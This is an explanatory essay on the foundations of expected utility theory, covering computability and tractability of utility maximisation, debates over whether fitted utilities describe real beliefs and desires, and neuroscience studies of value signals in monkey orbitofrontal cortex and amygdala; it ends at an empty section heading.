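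A model's failures outside its intended range don't always matter. A critic in Mises Wire asks what as-if predictions need to be accurate enough for, and Dekel and Lipman's insurance example suggests an answer. A man insures his house, and a model in which he dislikes all financial risk correctly predicts that he will insure his car and boat. He also plays poker with friends, which contradicts the model. An economist can ignore this contradiction when predicting his insurance purchases, but not when predicting his gambling.

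An agent who can calculate expected utility may also fail to behave as the model predicts in new conditions. If Clara faces ten outcomes and a queue behind her, she might give up calculating and order the usual. To predict her choices, an observer needs to know when she calculates as well as whether she can.

### Calculating a utility function from preferences

An economist who wants to predict an agent's choices must calculate even if the agent never does, and for that she needs its utility function. In general, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only that one exists. With finitely many outcomes, she can find it using the halving method used to find the utility of the book. But economists often work with infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, and with lotteries such as normal distributions, which spread probability over all of them. Lopez-Wild observes that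 the standard proof relies on a matching probability for each lottery without showing how to compute it.

He proves that some program can compute a utility function for the agent to any desired precision if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, vary continuously and are suitably computable. The main computability condition concerns simple lotteries, which have finitely many outcomes, taken from a suitable list, and fractions for probabilities. For each simple lottery, one program must be able to keep listing regions of lotteries that together cover everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another must be able to do the same for everything the agent likes strictly less.

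The economist can find the book's utility only to a limited precision. With the trip at 1 and nothing at 0, she can't check whether the book is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the trip, because if it is, it appears on neither of that gamble's lists and she waits for ever. But she can run the lists for a one-third chance and a two-thirds chance of the trip side by side. The book must be better than the first gamble, worse than the second, or both, so it eventually appears on one of the lists, and she can discard a third of the range of possible utilities. Repeating this on the remaining range brings its width below 0.001 after 18 rounds.

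Lopez-Wild has only a partial result in the other direction. He shows that if the utility function is computable and the set of outcomes is *computably compact*, the ranking by expected utility is computable too. A set is computably compact if, whenever an endless list of regions covers it, a program can find a point in the list by which the regions already cover it. Sums of money from £0 to £100 form such a set, but sums with no upper limit do not. The condition lets a program compute a bound on the utilities. Without a bound, a tiny error in the probabilities could change the expected utility a lot, since a one-in-a-million chance of a prize with utility 1,000,000 adds 1 to it. Nobody has shown whether the result holds without the condition.

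"Computable" here describes what some program could do. The economist can run the program, and the agent need not contain it. The beam with its hooks has computable preferences, though it has never produced a numerical utility. The program need not be fast either, because computability theory allows any finite amount of time and memory. A program that took a billion years to find the utility of the book would count, and Lopez-Wild leaves the search for efficient methods to later work.

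### Which utility functions an agent can maximise quickly

Camara asks which utility functions an agent with limited time can exactly maximise when it has many decisions to make at once. He requires the agent's way of choosing to be *tractable*, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This limit is generous, since even the hundredth power would qualify.

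Suppose a host must decide whether to serve each of 30 dishes hot or cold. Every guest has two wishes, such as hot soup and cold fish, and is content if at least one comes true. The host wins a prize if a guest picked at random is content, so her expected utility is the share of guests who are content. She has 2³⁰ possible plans, more than a billion.

A second granted wish adds nothing for a guest who is already content, so the best way to serve the soup depends on how the host serves the fish. If a guest's contentment were instead the number of wishes granted, she could serve each dish the way more guests want it, comparing only 60 options, two for each dish. As it is, finding the best plan is a problem called MAX 2-SAT. No algorithm solves every case of it in tractable time if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly.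 In a 2018 poll, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture.

Camara's proof uses the same idea for a whole class of utility functions. He considers agents for whom the positions of the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who cares only about her total income from many assets. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can be tractable and maximise expected utility only if her utility function is *additively separable*, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each decision:

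u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

She then chooses as if she considered each decision on its own, which psychologists call narrow choice bracketing. The investor's utility depends on her total income, and it splits into separate terms only if it is linear in that total, so she can't dislike risk if she chooses this way. A cautious investor who considered her assets together would still have a utility function, but no tractable method would maximise its expected value on every menu.

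A little more is possible when decisions are not interchangeable. Camara gives the example of someone who chooses a city along with petrol, snow boots and other goods. She values petrol more in Los Angeles and boots more in Chicago, but within either city she can consider each product separately. So she works out the best purchases for each city and then compares the cities. If each decision is drawn as a point, and a line joins any two decisions whose contributions to her utility are not separable, every line has the choice of city at one end.

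The general condition is that this network stays sparse as decisions are added. Sparseness is measured by the network's Hadwiger number, which is the largest number of points, all joined to one another, that can be obtained by deleting points and lines or merging neighbouring points. For the choice of city and products it is 2, however many products there are. Assuming a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, Camara shows that a tractable agent can maximise expected utility only if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The converse holds for menus that let the agent make each decision freely, as long as the utilities are easy to compute.

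An agent choosing between two or three lotteries can still evaluate each one and take the best, and by calculation it can quickly do the same for all 92,378 lotteries over ten outcomes. The difficulty arises when a menu combines many decisions, because a short description can then stand for an enormous number of options.

Camara's results in *Tractable Choice* don't assume that people are computers, only that they can't efficiently solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. He also considers the objection that people rarely meet the worst cases. He imagines a method that takes a minute for 99 per cent of menus and a year for the rest. A sensible person might stop after a minute and settle for something less than the best. Her choices are tractable, but she does not maximise expected utility, because the theory requires the best choice every time. On his account, the objection is therefore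 to the strictness of expected-utility theory.

Camara proves that if an agent meets both requirements, its utility function is efficiently computable. An observer can find a utility by varying the odds, as in the search for the utility of the book, and this is quick because the agent gives each answer quickly. Anyone with a copy of the agent's program could therefore build a reasonably fast program to compute its utilities, even if the original contained no such calculation.

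When an agent starts with a goal and has limited time, satisfying the expected-utility axioms can make it less effective at achieving that goal. The host wants as many contented guests as possible, a goal she has before she ranks any plans. She could take the dishes one by one and serve each in the way that satisfies more of the guests who are not yet content. This method is quick and always satisfies at least half as many guests as the best plan would. Camara shows that for many goals such shortcuts violate the axioms. He also shows, under a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no tractable method that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result, however small. An observer who checked the host's choices against the axioms would find her inconsistent, but if she switched to a quick method that satisfied them, at some parties she would please almost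 none of the guests she could have pleased.

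## Whether the fitted utility function describes the agent's mind

If a utility function fitted to an agent's choices assigns 1 to the trip and 0.6 to the book, an observer may conclude that the agent wants the trip more. If the agent bets on heavy traffic, the observer may conclude that she expects it. Under the as-if interpretation, these conclusions only summarise her choices. Realists about utility think the conclusions are true only if they describe something in the agent. No representation theorem can establish by itself that they do.

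### Holmes with Moriarty's desires

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers, and carries out, the plan that keeps her safe.

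Suppose both men think plan A would keep Adler safe with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.1. Before the blow, her safety has utility 1 for Holmes and her danger has utility 0, so A has expected utility 0.9 and B 0.1. The blow reverses these utilities, so A now has expected utility 0.1 and B 0.9, but he still chooses A. He has stopped maximising expected utility, but his preferences still satisfy every axiom. An observer who applies the theorem to his preferences will find the old utilities, which no longer describe his desires.

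Meacham and Weisberg argue that the representation theorem doesn't rule out a person's desires differing this much from his preferences. Ruling that out would take a further assumption, a law connecting the two. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one, and we can likewise represent an agent as maximizing a utility function even if that function doesn't describe its mind.

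### Five ways to close the gap

Meacham and Weisberg consider five assumptions that might connect the fitted functions with people's actual beliefs and desires.

On the *actual* view, people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the fitted functions describe what people believe and want. The Allais choices and preference reversals are evidence against the first claim. The second conflicts with how beliefs and desires interact with fear, anger and habit. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many would also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. An observer could attribute to them a special love of bargains, and could add every other impulse to the utility function in the same way. Utility would then be whatever is left of preference after accounting for belief, and no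 longer what we ordinarily mean by desire.

The *approximate* view requires only a rough match. Meacham and Weisberg object that rank-dependent theories and prospect theory are equally abstract and predict people's choices better, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. They also think the part of the approximation that survives is what everyone already knew, for example that people tend to stake more on what they think more likely.

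On the *counterfactual* view, the fitted functions describe the beliefs and desires a person would have if her preferences satisfied the axioms. Nobody has evidence about such people, and a person could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, including by combining different beliefs with a different decision rule. Meacham and Weisberg compare this view to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. A person might become a perfect utilitarian by losing those desires, but she might also do so through an iron will or by befriending every sentient being. We also can't learn anything from this view about the beliefs and desires of people as they are.

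The remaining two views are definitions. The *stipulative* view defines an agent's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. This makes the description true by definition, but people who break the axioms have no utilities, and the definition gives no reason to connect the word with what anyone wants. The *explicative* view adds that the new concept is a good replacement for the old one. Meacham and Weisberg judge this claim by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirements that a replacement be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. They accept that the defined utilities are simple and precise. But these utilities apply to few of the people who have desires, and they are useless for giving advice, because anyone who has them already maximises expected utility.

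Several of these objections depend on people violating the axioms, so they would be weaker against an agent whose preferences satisfied the axioms. The Holmes example would be just as strong, because his preferences satisfy them all.

The same gap affects the argument that people ought to maximise expected utility because they ought to satisfy the axioms. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones has a glass of old malt whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given his beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. If the rest of his preferences match those of someone with puritanical desires who maximises expected utility, Jones satisfies the axioms but does not maximise expected utility given his own beliefs and desires.

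### Different beliefs, same preferences

Savage's theorem gives an agent unique probabilities only if she ranks acts by expected utility and has the same utilities in every state. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that if we allow a different rule for ranking acts, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

Suppose an agent gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.7 and light traffic 0.3, and we replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1. Heavy traffic then has the value 7.3, light traffic 3.7, and "heavy or light traffic", which is certain, has the value 10. These values can't be probabilities on any scale, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11, not 10. The book has a utility of 0.6 in either kind of traffic. If the agent multiplied each b value by the utility and added the results, the book would be worth 10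 × 0.6 = 6 when she treated all traffic as one event, but 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 when she treated heavy and light traffic separately.

The new rule therefore subtracts the utility of each outcome once. For an act that gives an outcome of utility u(E) in each event E, it calculates

Σ (b(E)·u(E) − u(E)) = Σ 9p(E)·u(E) = 9 × expected utility.

A ticket for the trip if traffic is heavy is worth (7.3 × 1 − 1) + 0 = 6.3, and the book for certain is worth 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4. These values are nine times the expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Every other act's value is also nine times its expected utility, so both rules rank the acts the same way.

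We can likewise replace each utility u with v = 10ᵘ and rank lotteries by the average logarithm of v. The trip then scores 10, the book scores about 4, and getting nothing scores 1. The logarithm undoes the change, so every preference stays the same. But the step from the book to the trip is two thirds the size of the step from nothing to the book on the old scale, and about twice its size on the new one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes the ratio of these steps only for an agent whose rule is to average her utilities.

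Rank-dependent theory provides a rival description that is easier to imagine being true of a real person. It replaces each probability with its square root, which gives heavy traffic a value of about 0.84, and then squares these values before using them as weights. The result describes someone who is more confident of heavy traffic than the original agent and more cautious about gambling, but who makes all the same choices. State-dependent utilities allow even larger differences in belief.

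Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them. People who want to argue from representation theorems that rational beliefs are probabilities can give up realism about degrees of belief, or treat only comparisons as real, such as "she finds heavy traffic more likely than rain". Otherwise they need other grounds for choosing one representation, such as its simplicity or its fit with the rest of what we know.

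Meacham and Weisberg think an account of belief needs more than comparisons of confidence. People don't hesitate when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. How much their confidence in the two options differs presumably explains some of the difference in response time. Response times provide evidence that the choices themselves don't, and a purely comparative account of belief makes poor use of it.

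The philosopher David Christensen has instead tried to derive probabilities from the norm that an agent ought to prefer staking a prize on whichever event she finds more likely. But this norm restricts only the order of her degrees of belief, and b puts events in the same order as p.

### A perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a parallel result about goals in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people do not always pursue their goals well. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which gives its goals, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

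Suppose a café customer's R assigns Clara's values of 10 to tea, 9 to coffee and 0 to milk, and she perfectly maximises its expected value. She takes the coffee, worth 9, over the faulty machine, whose expected value is 5. A second customer has the opposite goals, −R, which assign −10 to tea, −9 to coffee and 0 to milk, and she perfectly minimises their expected value. She also takes the coffee, because −9 is lower than −5. An option has the highest expected R exactly when it has the lowest expected −R, so no choice can distinguish the two customers. The choices also fit a customer with no goals whose planner always produces the same fixed behaviour, as Anna's card does.

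Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the minimiser's description needs little more than two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd combinations of goals and planner always have descriptions nearly as short as that of the simplest combination that fits the behaviour. An accurate account of a person's goals and biases would probably be much longer. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about how people's goals relate to their behaviour, and that observing more behaviour cannot replace those assumptions.

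The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem excludes the minimiser by convention, since it assigns higher utility to the options an agent prefers. An observer who only wants to predict the customer's orders can accept this convention, because the predictions are the same whether she is treated as a maximiser or a minimiser. But somebody who wants to bring her the drink she most wants has to decide whether that is tea or milk, and the two accounts differ on this.

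### When the best fit is all there is

Many philosophers would deny that the minimiser desires milk. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) describes *functionalism* as the view that a state counts as a mental state because of the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences motivate her. If nothing ever moves the minimiser towards milk, a functionalist has no reason to count the state that scores milk highest as a desire for it.

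Interpretivists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation assigns her, and that there is no additional fact for the interpretation to miss. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a good interpretation must be charitable, making the agent reasonably rational where it can. Charity favours interpreting her as a maximiser rather than a minimiser, because a minimiser defeats her own purposes every time. Armstrong and Mindermann would count charity as one of the extra assumptions the observer needs. An interpretivist can agree that behaviour alone is not enough, but she thinks charity is part of what it means to attribute desires, so it is not a guess about something hidden.

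Interpretivists can question the story about Holmes in the same way. If he still fears for Adler, speaks of her with affection and is relieved when she escapes, there is little reason to say he has Moriarty's desires. But suppose he is disappointed when she escapes and cannot explain why he keeps helping her. The best interpretation of everything about him might then be that he wants her in danger and acts against his desires, which differs from the interpretation that fits his choices alone. An interpretivist who takes "overall" seriously therefore has to consider evidence about what an agent feels, says and has seen, and she can't assume that a utility function fitted to choices will fit that evidence too.

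Interpretivists and functionalists disagree about Anna, who follows her card. An interpretivist may be satisfied if one utility function fits everything she does. A functionalist who looks for a state that motivates her will find many separate underlinings, each of which settles one choice, but no stored value for tea that she uses across choices.

### When two representations say the same thing

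Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defends realism but denies that every rival representation describes a different mind. He compares beliefs to lengths. If we lay a 2-metre rod end to end with a 3-metre rod, the lengths add up to 5 metres. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its number of metres. The rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get 100,000. We would have to rewrite every physical law that mentions length, but we would still be describing the same rods.

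Elliott applies this idea to whole decision theories. Two theories have the same structure if we can pair up their models so that the two models in each pair have the same preferences, and each independent factor in one theory has a counterpart in the other. A single rule must convert every value of a factor into the corresponding value of its counterpart. In expected utility theory, the independent factors are beliefs and utilities, since any admissible beliefs can occur with any utilities.

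By this standard, Zynda's agent with b = 9p + 1 is the original agent in another notation, and so is the agent whose utilities we replaced with powers of ten. The confident but cautious person is different because rank-dependent theory has a third factor, her attitude to risk, which could change while her beliefs stayed the same. Elliott allows that her beliefs and her attitude to risk might together be a more detailed version of what expected utility theory calls belief, but her 0.84 would then be only part of it. State-dependent utilities fail to meet the standard because one utility for a trip becomes several, one for each state, and no single rule can convert the original utility into all of them.

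A realist can also use this to answer Zynda's suggestion that only what all the representations share is real. To find the combined length of two rods laid end to end, we add their lengths if we measure in metres, but multiply the numbers if we write x metres as 10^x. Either way, a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod still make one of 5 metres. Differences in confidence can likewise have real sizes, even if another notation expresses them differently.

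Elliott's test also applies to the minimiser. If low values of −R mark what she wants most, then −R is R on a reversed scale, and she is the same agent as the maximiser. She is a different agent only if high values of −R still stand for what she wants. So the formulas alone don't determine whether Armstrong and Mindermann's two customers differ; we also have to know what the numbers stand for in each customer.

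When two representations differ, the test does not show which is correct. The agent who is neutral about risk and 0.7 confident of heavy traffic makes the same choices as the cautious agent who is 0.84 confident, so we need other facts about an agent to choose between the two descriptions. Elliott suspects that degrees of belief are patterns of connections between nerve cells, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour, so it matters how the agent responds to evidence. If she has seen traffic jams on 70 of the last 100 mornings and knows nothing else about today, 0.7 is the more natural interpretation.

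### Gul and Pesendorfer's mindless economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, reject all such evidence for economics. As Dietrich and List report their position, economists should test theories only against choices, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. A theory should also represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. On this view, the accounts of the cautious agent and her risk-neutral double are the same theory, so economists have no question to settle about which agent is real.

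Dietrich and List reply that the evidence a science can use changes as its methods improve, so economists have no general reason to exclude what people report or how their bodies respond. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists use pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived. An economist might use only choice data, perhaps to keep economics distinct from psychology, and still treat the data as evidence of real preferences. Dietrich and List point out that the phrase "revealed preference" suggests that choices reveal something other than choices.

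Their positive argument starts from how scientists in other fields treat things they can't observe directly. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories could not be true without electrons. The best theories of economic choice contain relations and functions that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these relations and functions correspond to something real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

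This argument supports belief in the mental states posited by whichever theory best explains people's choices. If that is rank-dependent theory rather than expected utility theory, the argument supports rank-dependent theory's utilities and attitudes to risk. It also doesn't show that every numerical comparison of utilities describes something real. Dietrich and List accept that most economists see no fact about whether one outcome has twice the utility of another. New evidence can also undermine the conclusion, since someone who discovers Anna's card has an independent reason to doubt that a theory of preferences and beliefs explains her orders.

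The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest shows why the choice of explanation matters in practice. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Without the large apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. He may dislike taking the largest apple on offer, so that his preferences depend on the alternatives as well as on the apple he gets. Or he may want the biggest apple he can get but follow a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit his choices, but they could lead us to expect different answers if we asked him, and perhaps different choices when nobody is watching.

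Dietrich and List would decide between the explanations using the guest's answers, his choices in new situations, related social behaviour, physiological evidence and occasionally introspection. Gul and Pesendorfer could use his choices in new situations, but not his answers. Dekel and Lipman think economists should predict choices, but argue that other kinds of evidence, properly interpreted, can help them do it. On their view, an economist who only wants to predict the guest's choices may still have a reason to ask him about manners.

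### Starting from beliefs and desires

If utilities come from preferences, the advice to maximise their expected value is unnecessary, as Dreier argued. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, thinks this makes the theory useless as a standard for criticising preferences. When someone's preferences do not match the calculation, the orthodox theorist has to say that the probabilities and utilities in it were never hers. Easwaran starts instead with her probabilities and utilities and derives what she ought to prefer. On this approach, Jones makes a mistake when he pours away the whisky, and so does Holmes when he protects Adler against his new desires.

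An older argument in the same direction is that choosing the higher expected utility every time almost certainly gives a better total in the long run. Easwaran objects that a good series of choices can include bad ones, and that people make only finitely many choices. A long series can still end badly, so the agent needs some way to weigh a small chance of a very bad total against a large chance of a good one, which is the problem expected utility was supposed to solve.

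He begins with cases in which one act is clearly better than another, and extends them using cases in which two acts are equally good. Suppose an agent thinks a car park is equally likely to hold an even or an odd number of cars, and ranks a trip above a book, a book above a pen, and a pen above nothing. Compare two gambles:

| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| X | trip | pen |
| Y | nothing | book |

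X is better than Y if the number is even and worse if it is odd. But swapping Y's prizes should make no difference, because even and odd are equally likely. The swapped gamble gives the book if the number is even and nothing if it is odd, and X is better than that in both cases. So she ought to prefer X to Y.

Easwaran repeats similar steps with other indifferences. At each stage he checks that once the theory requires an agent to strictly prefer one act to another, it never requires her to be indifferent between them or to reverse her preference. He proves in this way that the required preferences are consistent, whereas the representation theorems take consistency as an axiom. Under some natural assumptions, his theory gives all the preferences that expected utility theory does, and some more. It may still leave some acts unranked, and he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

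Easwaran's approach needs evidence about beliefs and utilities that does not come from the preferences it is meant to judge. For beliefs, he points to Joyce's argument that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, requires degrees of belief to be probabilities, which gives a reason for the rules of probability that does not depend on betting. Such independent evidence is harder to find for utilities. The comparison of X and Y used only the order of the prizes, and Easwaran says some versions of his theory can work without well-defined numerical utilities. But most choices between a sure prize and a gamble also depend on how much more the agent wants one prize than another. If her choices between gambles are not allowed to define that difference, something else about her must, such as the strength of her cravings.

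## Evidence on whether the brain computes values

The strength of a craving can measure desire independently of choice only if some signal in the brain encodes it. Since around 2000, neuroscientists have looked for such signals by recording from single neurons while animals choose.

A brain signal that responds to rewards must meet three further conditions to count as an encoded utility. It should follow the animal's preferences across different goods, so that two offers the animal finds equally good produce the same signal. It should help predict the animal's choices. And if an experimenter changes the signal, the animal's choices should change to match. A signal that meets only the first two conditions might be a by-product of choosing. Similarly, a customer's smile at the sight of tea may track how much she likes it and predict her order without causing her to order it.

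### Grape juice measured in apple juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice chooses each equally often, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. A neuron that encodes value should then respond equally to two drops of grape and six of apple, although they differ in taste and volume. They found neurons that encoded value in this sense, whichever side of the display each juice appeared on.

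Later experiments by the same group estimate the exchange rate from a curve. Leaving aside the order of the offers, the probability that the monkey takes the apple juice is

Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(drops of apple / drops of grape)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The monkey is equally likely to take either juice when the expression in brackets is zero, so the exchange rate is exp(−a₀/a₁). The number a₁ measures how consistent the monkey is. With an exchange rate of three and an offer of four drops of apple for one of grape, it takes the apple 88 per cent of the time if a₁ is 4, but only 72 per cent if a₁ is 2.

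The choices alone show that a utility function can represent the monkey's preferences over these offers, apart from some noise. The neurons' activity is evidence that its brain also encodes one. But an exchange rate between sure amounts doesn't determine whether six drops are worth twice as much as three, so it can't be used to assign utilities to gambles.

A stored value should also stay the same when the alternatives change. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported that some neurons encode value this way. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares them to neurons that respond the same way to steak whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. Choices that follow such stable values can't form a cycle.

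The signal also changes when the animal's wants change. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed them, their choices showed that some rewards were losing their appeal faster than others, and the neurons' responses fell accordingly. Neurons that responded only to sweetness or volume would not have changed this way. Similarly, a study in people described in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* found that activity in part of the same region tracked the rate at which participants traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

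### Changing the signal with a current

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed a small electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys to test whether the signal affects choice (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020). The current excites neurons for both juices, but it should favour the juice with the wider range of values on offer, because these neurons adjust their firing to that range. Suppose that grape offers in one session range in value from 0 to 10 and apple offers from 0 to 5. If the current raises firing by a tenth of its full range, it adds 1 to the value of the grape juice and only 0.5 to the value of the apple juice.

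The shift in the exchange rate did depend on the difference between the ranges, although the effect was modest. Across 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the correlation was at least 0.34. The monkeys might instead have responded to the disturbance by taking whichever juice they usually chose, so Ballesta and colleagues looked only at the 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. In those sessions, the correlation was at least 0.45. General confusion would not explain why the direction of the shift depended on the ranges. This is the best evidence that monkeys have encoded utilities, at least for juice.

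Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamps. Their two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, so they could compare them only once the second had appeared. When the current was on during the first offer (49 sessions), choices stayed about as consistent as before. When it was on during the second (42 sessions), choices became less consistent, but the exchange rate did not shift. Response times and error rates didn't change either, so the monkeys had probably not lost interest. The current seems to have disrupted the comparison without changing the values. This result comes closest to showing explicit computation, although a circuit that compares firing rates resembles the beam with its hooks at least as much as Clara's arithmetic.

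Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results on whether choice requires the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of this area in rats without affecting their choices between goods (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The method worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task that depends on the middle part. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that switching off the outer part in mice made their exchange rate between goods erratic (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020), and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found that rats needed a nearby part for their task (*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, 2023).

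Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict value, among other things. On their account, an animal does not need this area when it has already experienced the values directly. Another part of the brain would then have to represent the values, or the animal would have to choose without them.

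### A test with gambles

The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem matches each option with a gamble between a better option and a worse one. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) looked for these matches in two monkeys' amygdalae, structures deep in the brain.

Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml of juice for certain and a gamble that gives 0.6 ml half the time and 0.05 ml otherwise, an average of 0.325 ml. A neuron that tracked the average amount would respond less to the gamble than to the certain juice, while one that tracked the monkey's own values would respond equally to both. Grabenhorst and colleagues showed monkeys cues for the probability and amount of juice without offering a choice. The neurons responded equally to options between which the monkeys had been indifferent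 in a separate choice task.

The recordings by Grabenhorst and colleagues are evidence that neurons in monkeys encode values that combine probability with amount. They aren't evidence that the monkeys maximise expected utility, because rank-dependent theories also satisfy continuity, and monkeys violate independence. The researchers only recorded from the neurons, so their experiment does not show that changing these signals would change choices.

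### Signals that only resemble value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not routinely compute values. They define an option's value as a quantity on a single scale shared by all goods, which does not depend on what other options are available. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to, but deny that it normally chooses this way.

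Hayden and Niv point out that many neural signals don't meet the definition of value as independent of the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv say that most later findings also show some dependence on the alternatives. Neurons may be adjusting to the range on offer, as the stimulation experiments assume. But such a signal may also be the result of a comparison, in which case it can't be what the brain compared.

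Other things that vary with value could also produce the signals. Animals pay more attention to rewards they want and move faster to get them. With only three or four options, neurons that identify the options could also appear to encode value, because some will happen to fire most for the best one. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship.

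Hayden and Niv use honeybees to show how a signal can track value that nobody has calculated. When a swarm needs a new home, it sends out scouts. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. If the site seems good, she returns and advertises it, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. The scouts' signals correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee has worked out the overall value of any site.

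Hayden and Niv also describe a more basic problem. To distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference, researchers need a case where value and preference differ, but they infer value from preference. Drawing attention to an item can make people prefer it without changing the reward, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex then changes too. Hayden and Niv think a value signal should have stayed the same. A defender could reply that the item is now worth more to the person, but if value can change with every recent event, it explains no more than the events do.

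Hayden and Niv propose a test in which an animal learns that two cues each predict 0.1 ml of juice and a third predicts 0.2 ml. The first two cues are then shown together for the first time. If neurons encode value, they should respond to this pair as they do to the third cue. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this. A positive result would make it unlikely that the neurons were only identifying familiar cues. It would not establish that their signal is cardinal, since any signal that depends on the total amount of juice would give the same result.

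### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly which action to take, like the policy network at the two levers. In one version, the actor–critic model, an actor learns which actions to take, and a critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the animal takes there. If four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The weights identify a best action, but they don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

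There is some evidence that people learn which option to choose without learning what each option is worth. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. They then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although the other sometimes won. Someone who had learned the options' values on a single scale would not do this, but someone who had learned only which option to choose in each pair might. So might someone who had learned values relative to each pair's average, so the result is stronger evidence against a single scale than against values of any kind.

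Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that even these learners use value while they learn. To decide how much to strengthen an action, the learner needs one number for how well things went, and if the results include both food and danger, that number has to combine them. This argument supports an encoded value during learning, but it does not show that the animal has one when it later chooses, since by then it could be like Anna with a card that Clara filled in.

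Sripada also suggests that the brain uses value to decide which of its systems to follow. If one system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while another only selects B, the brain can't compare these outputs directly. But it can compare how well following each system has worked and how much effort each takes. In experiments he cites, people planned ahead more when the rewards were larger, but not when planning failed to improve their results. A rule of thinking harder whenever the stakes are high would not explain that exception.

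### Choosing by rank or by rule

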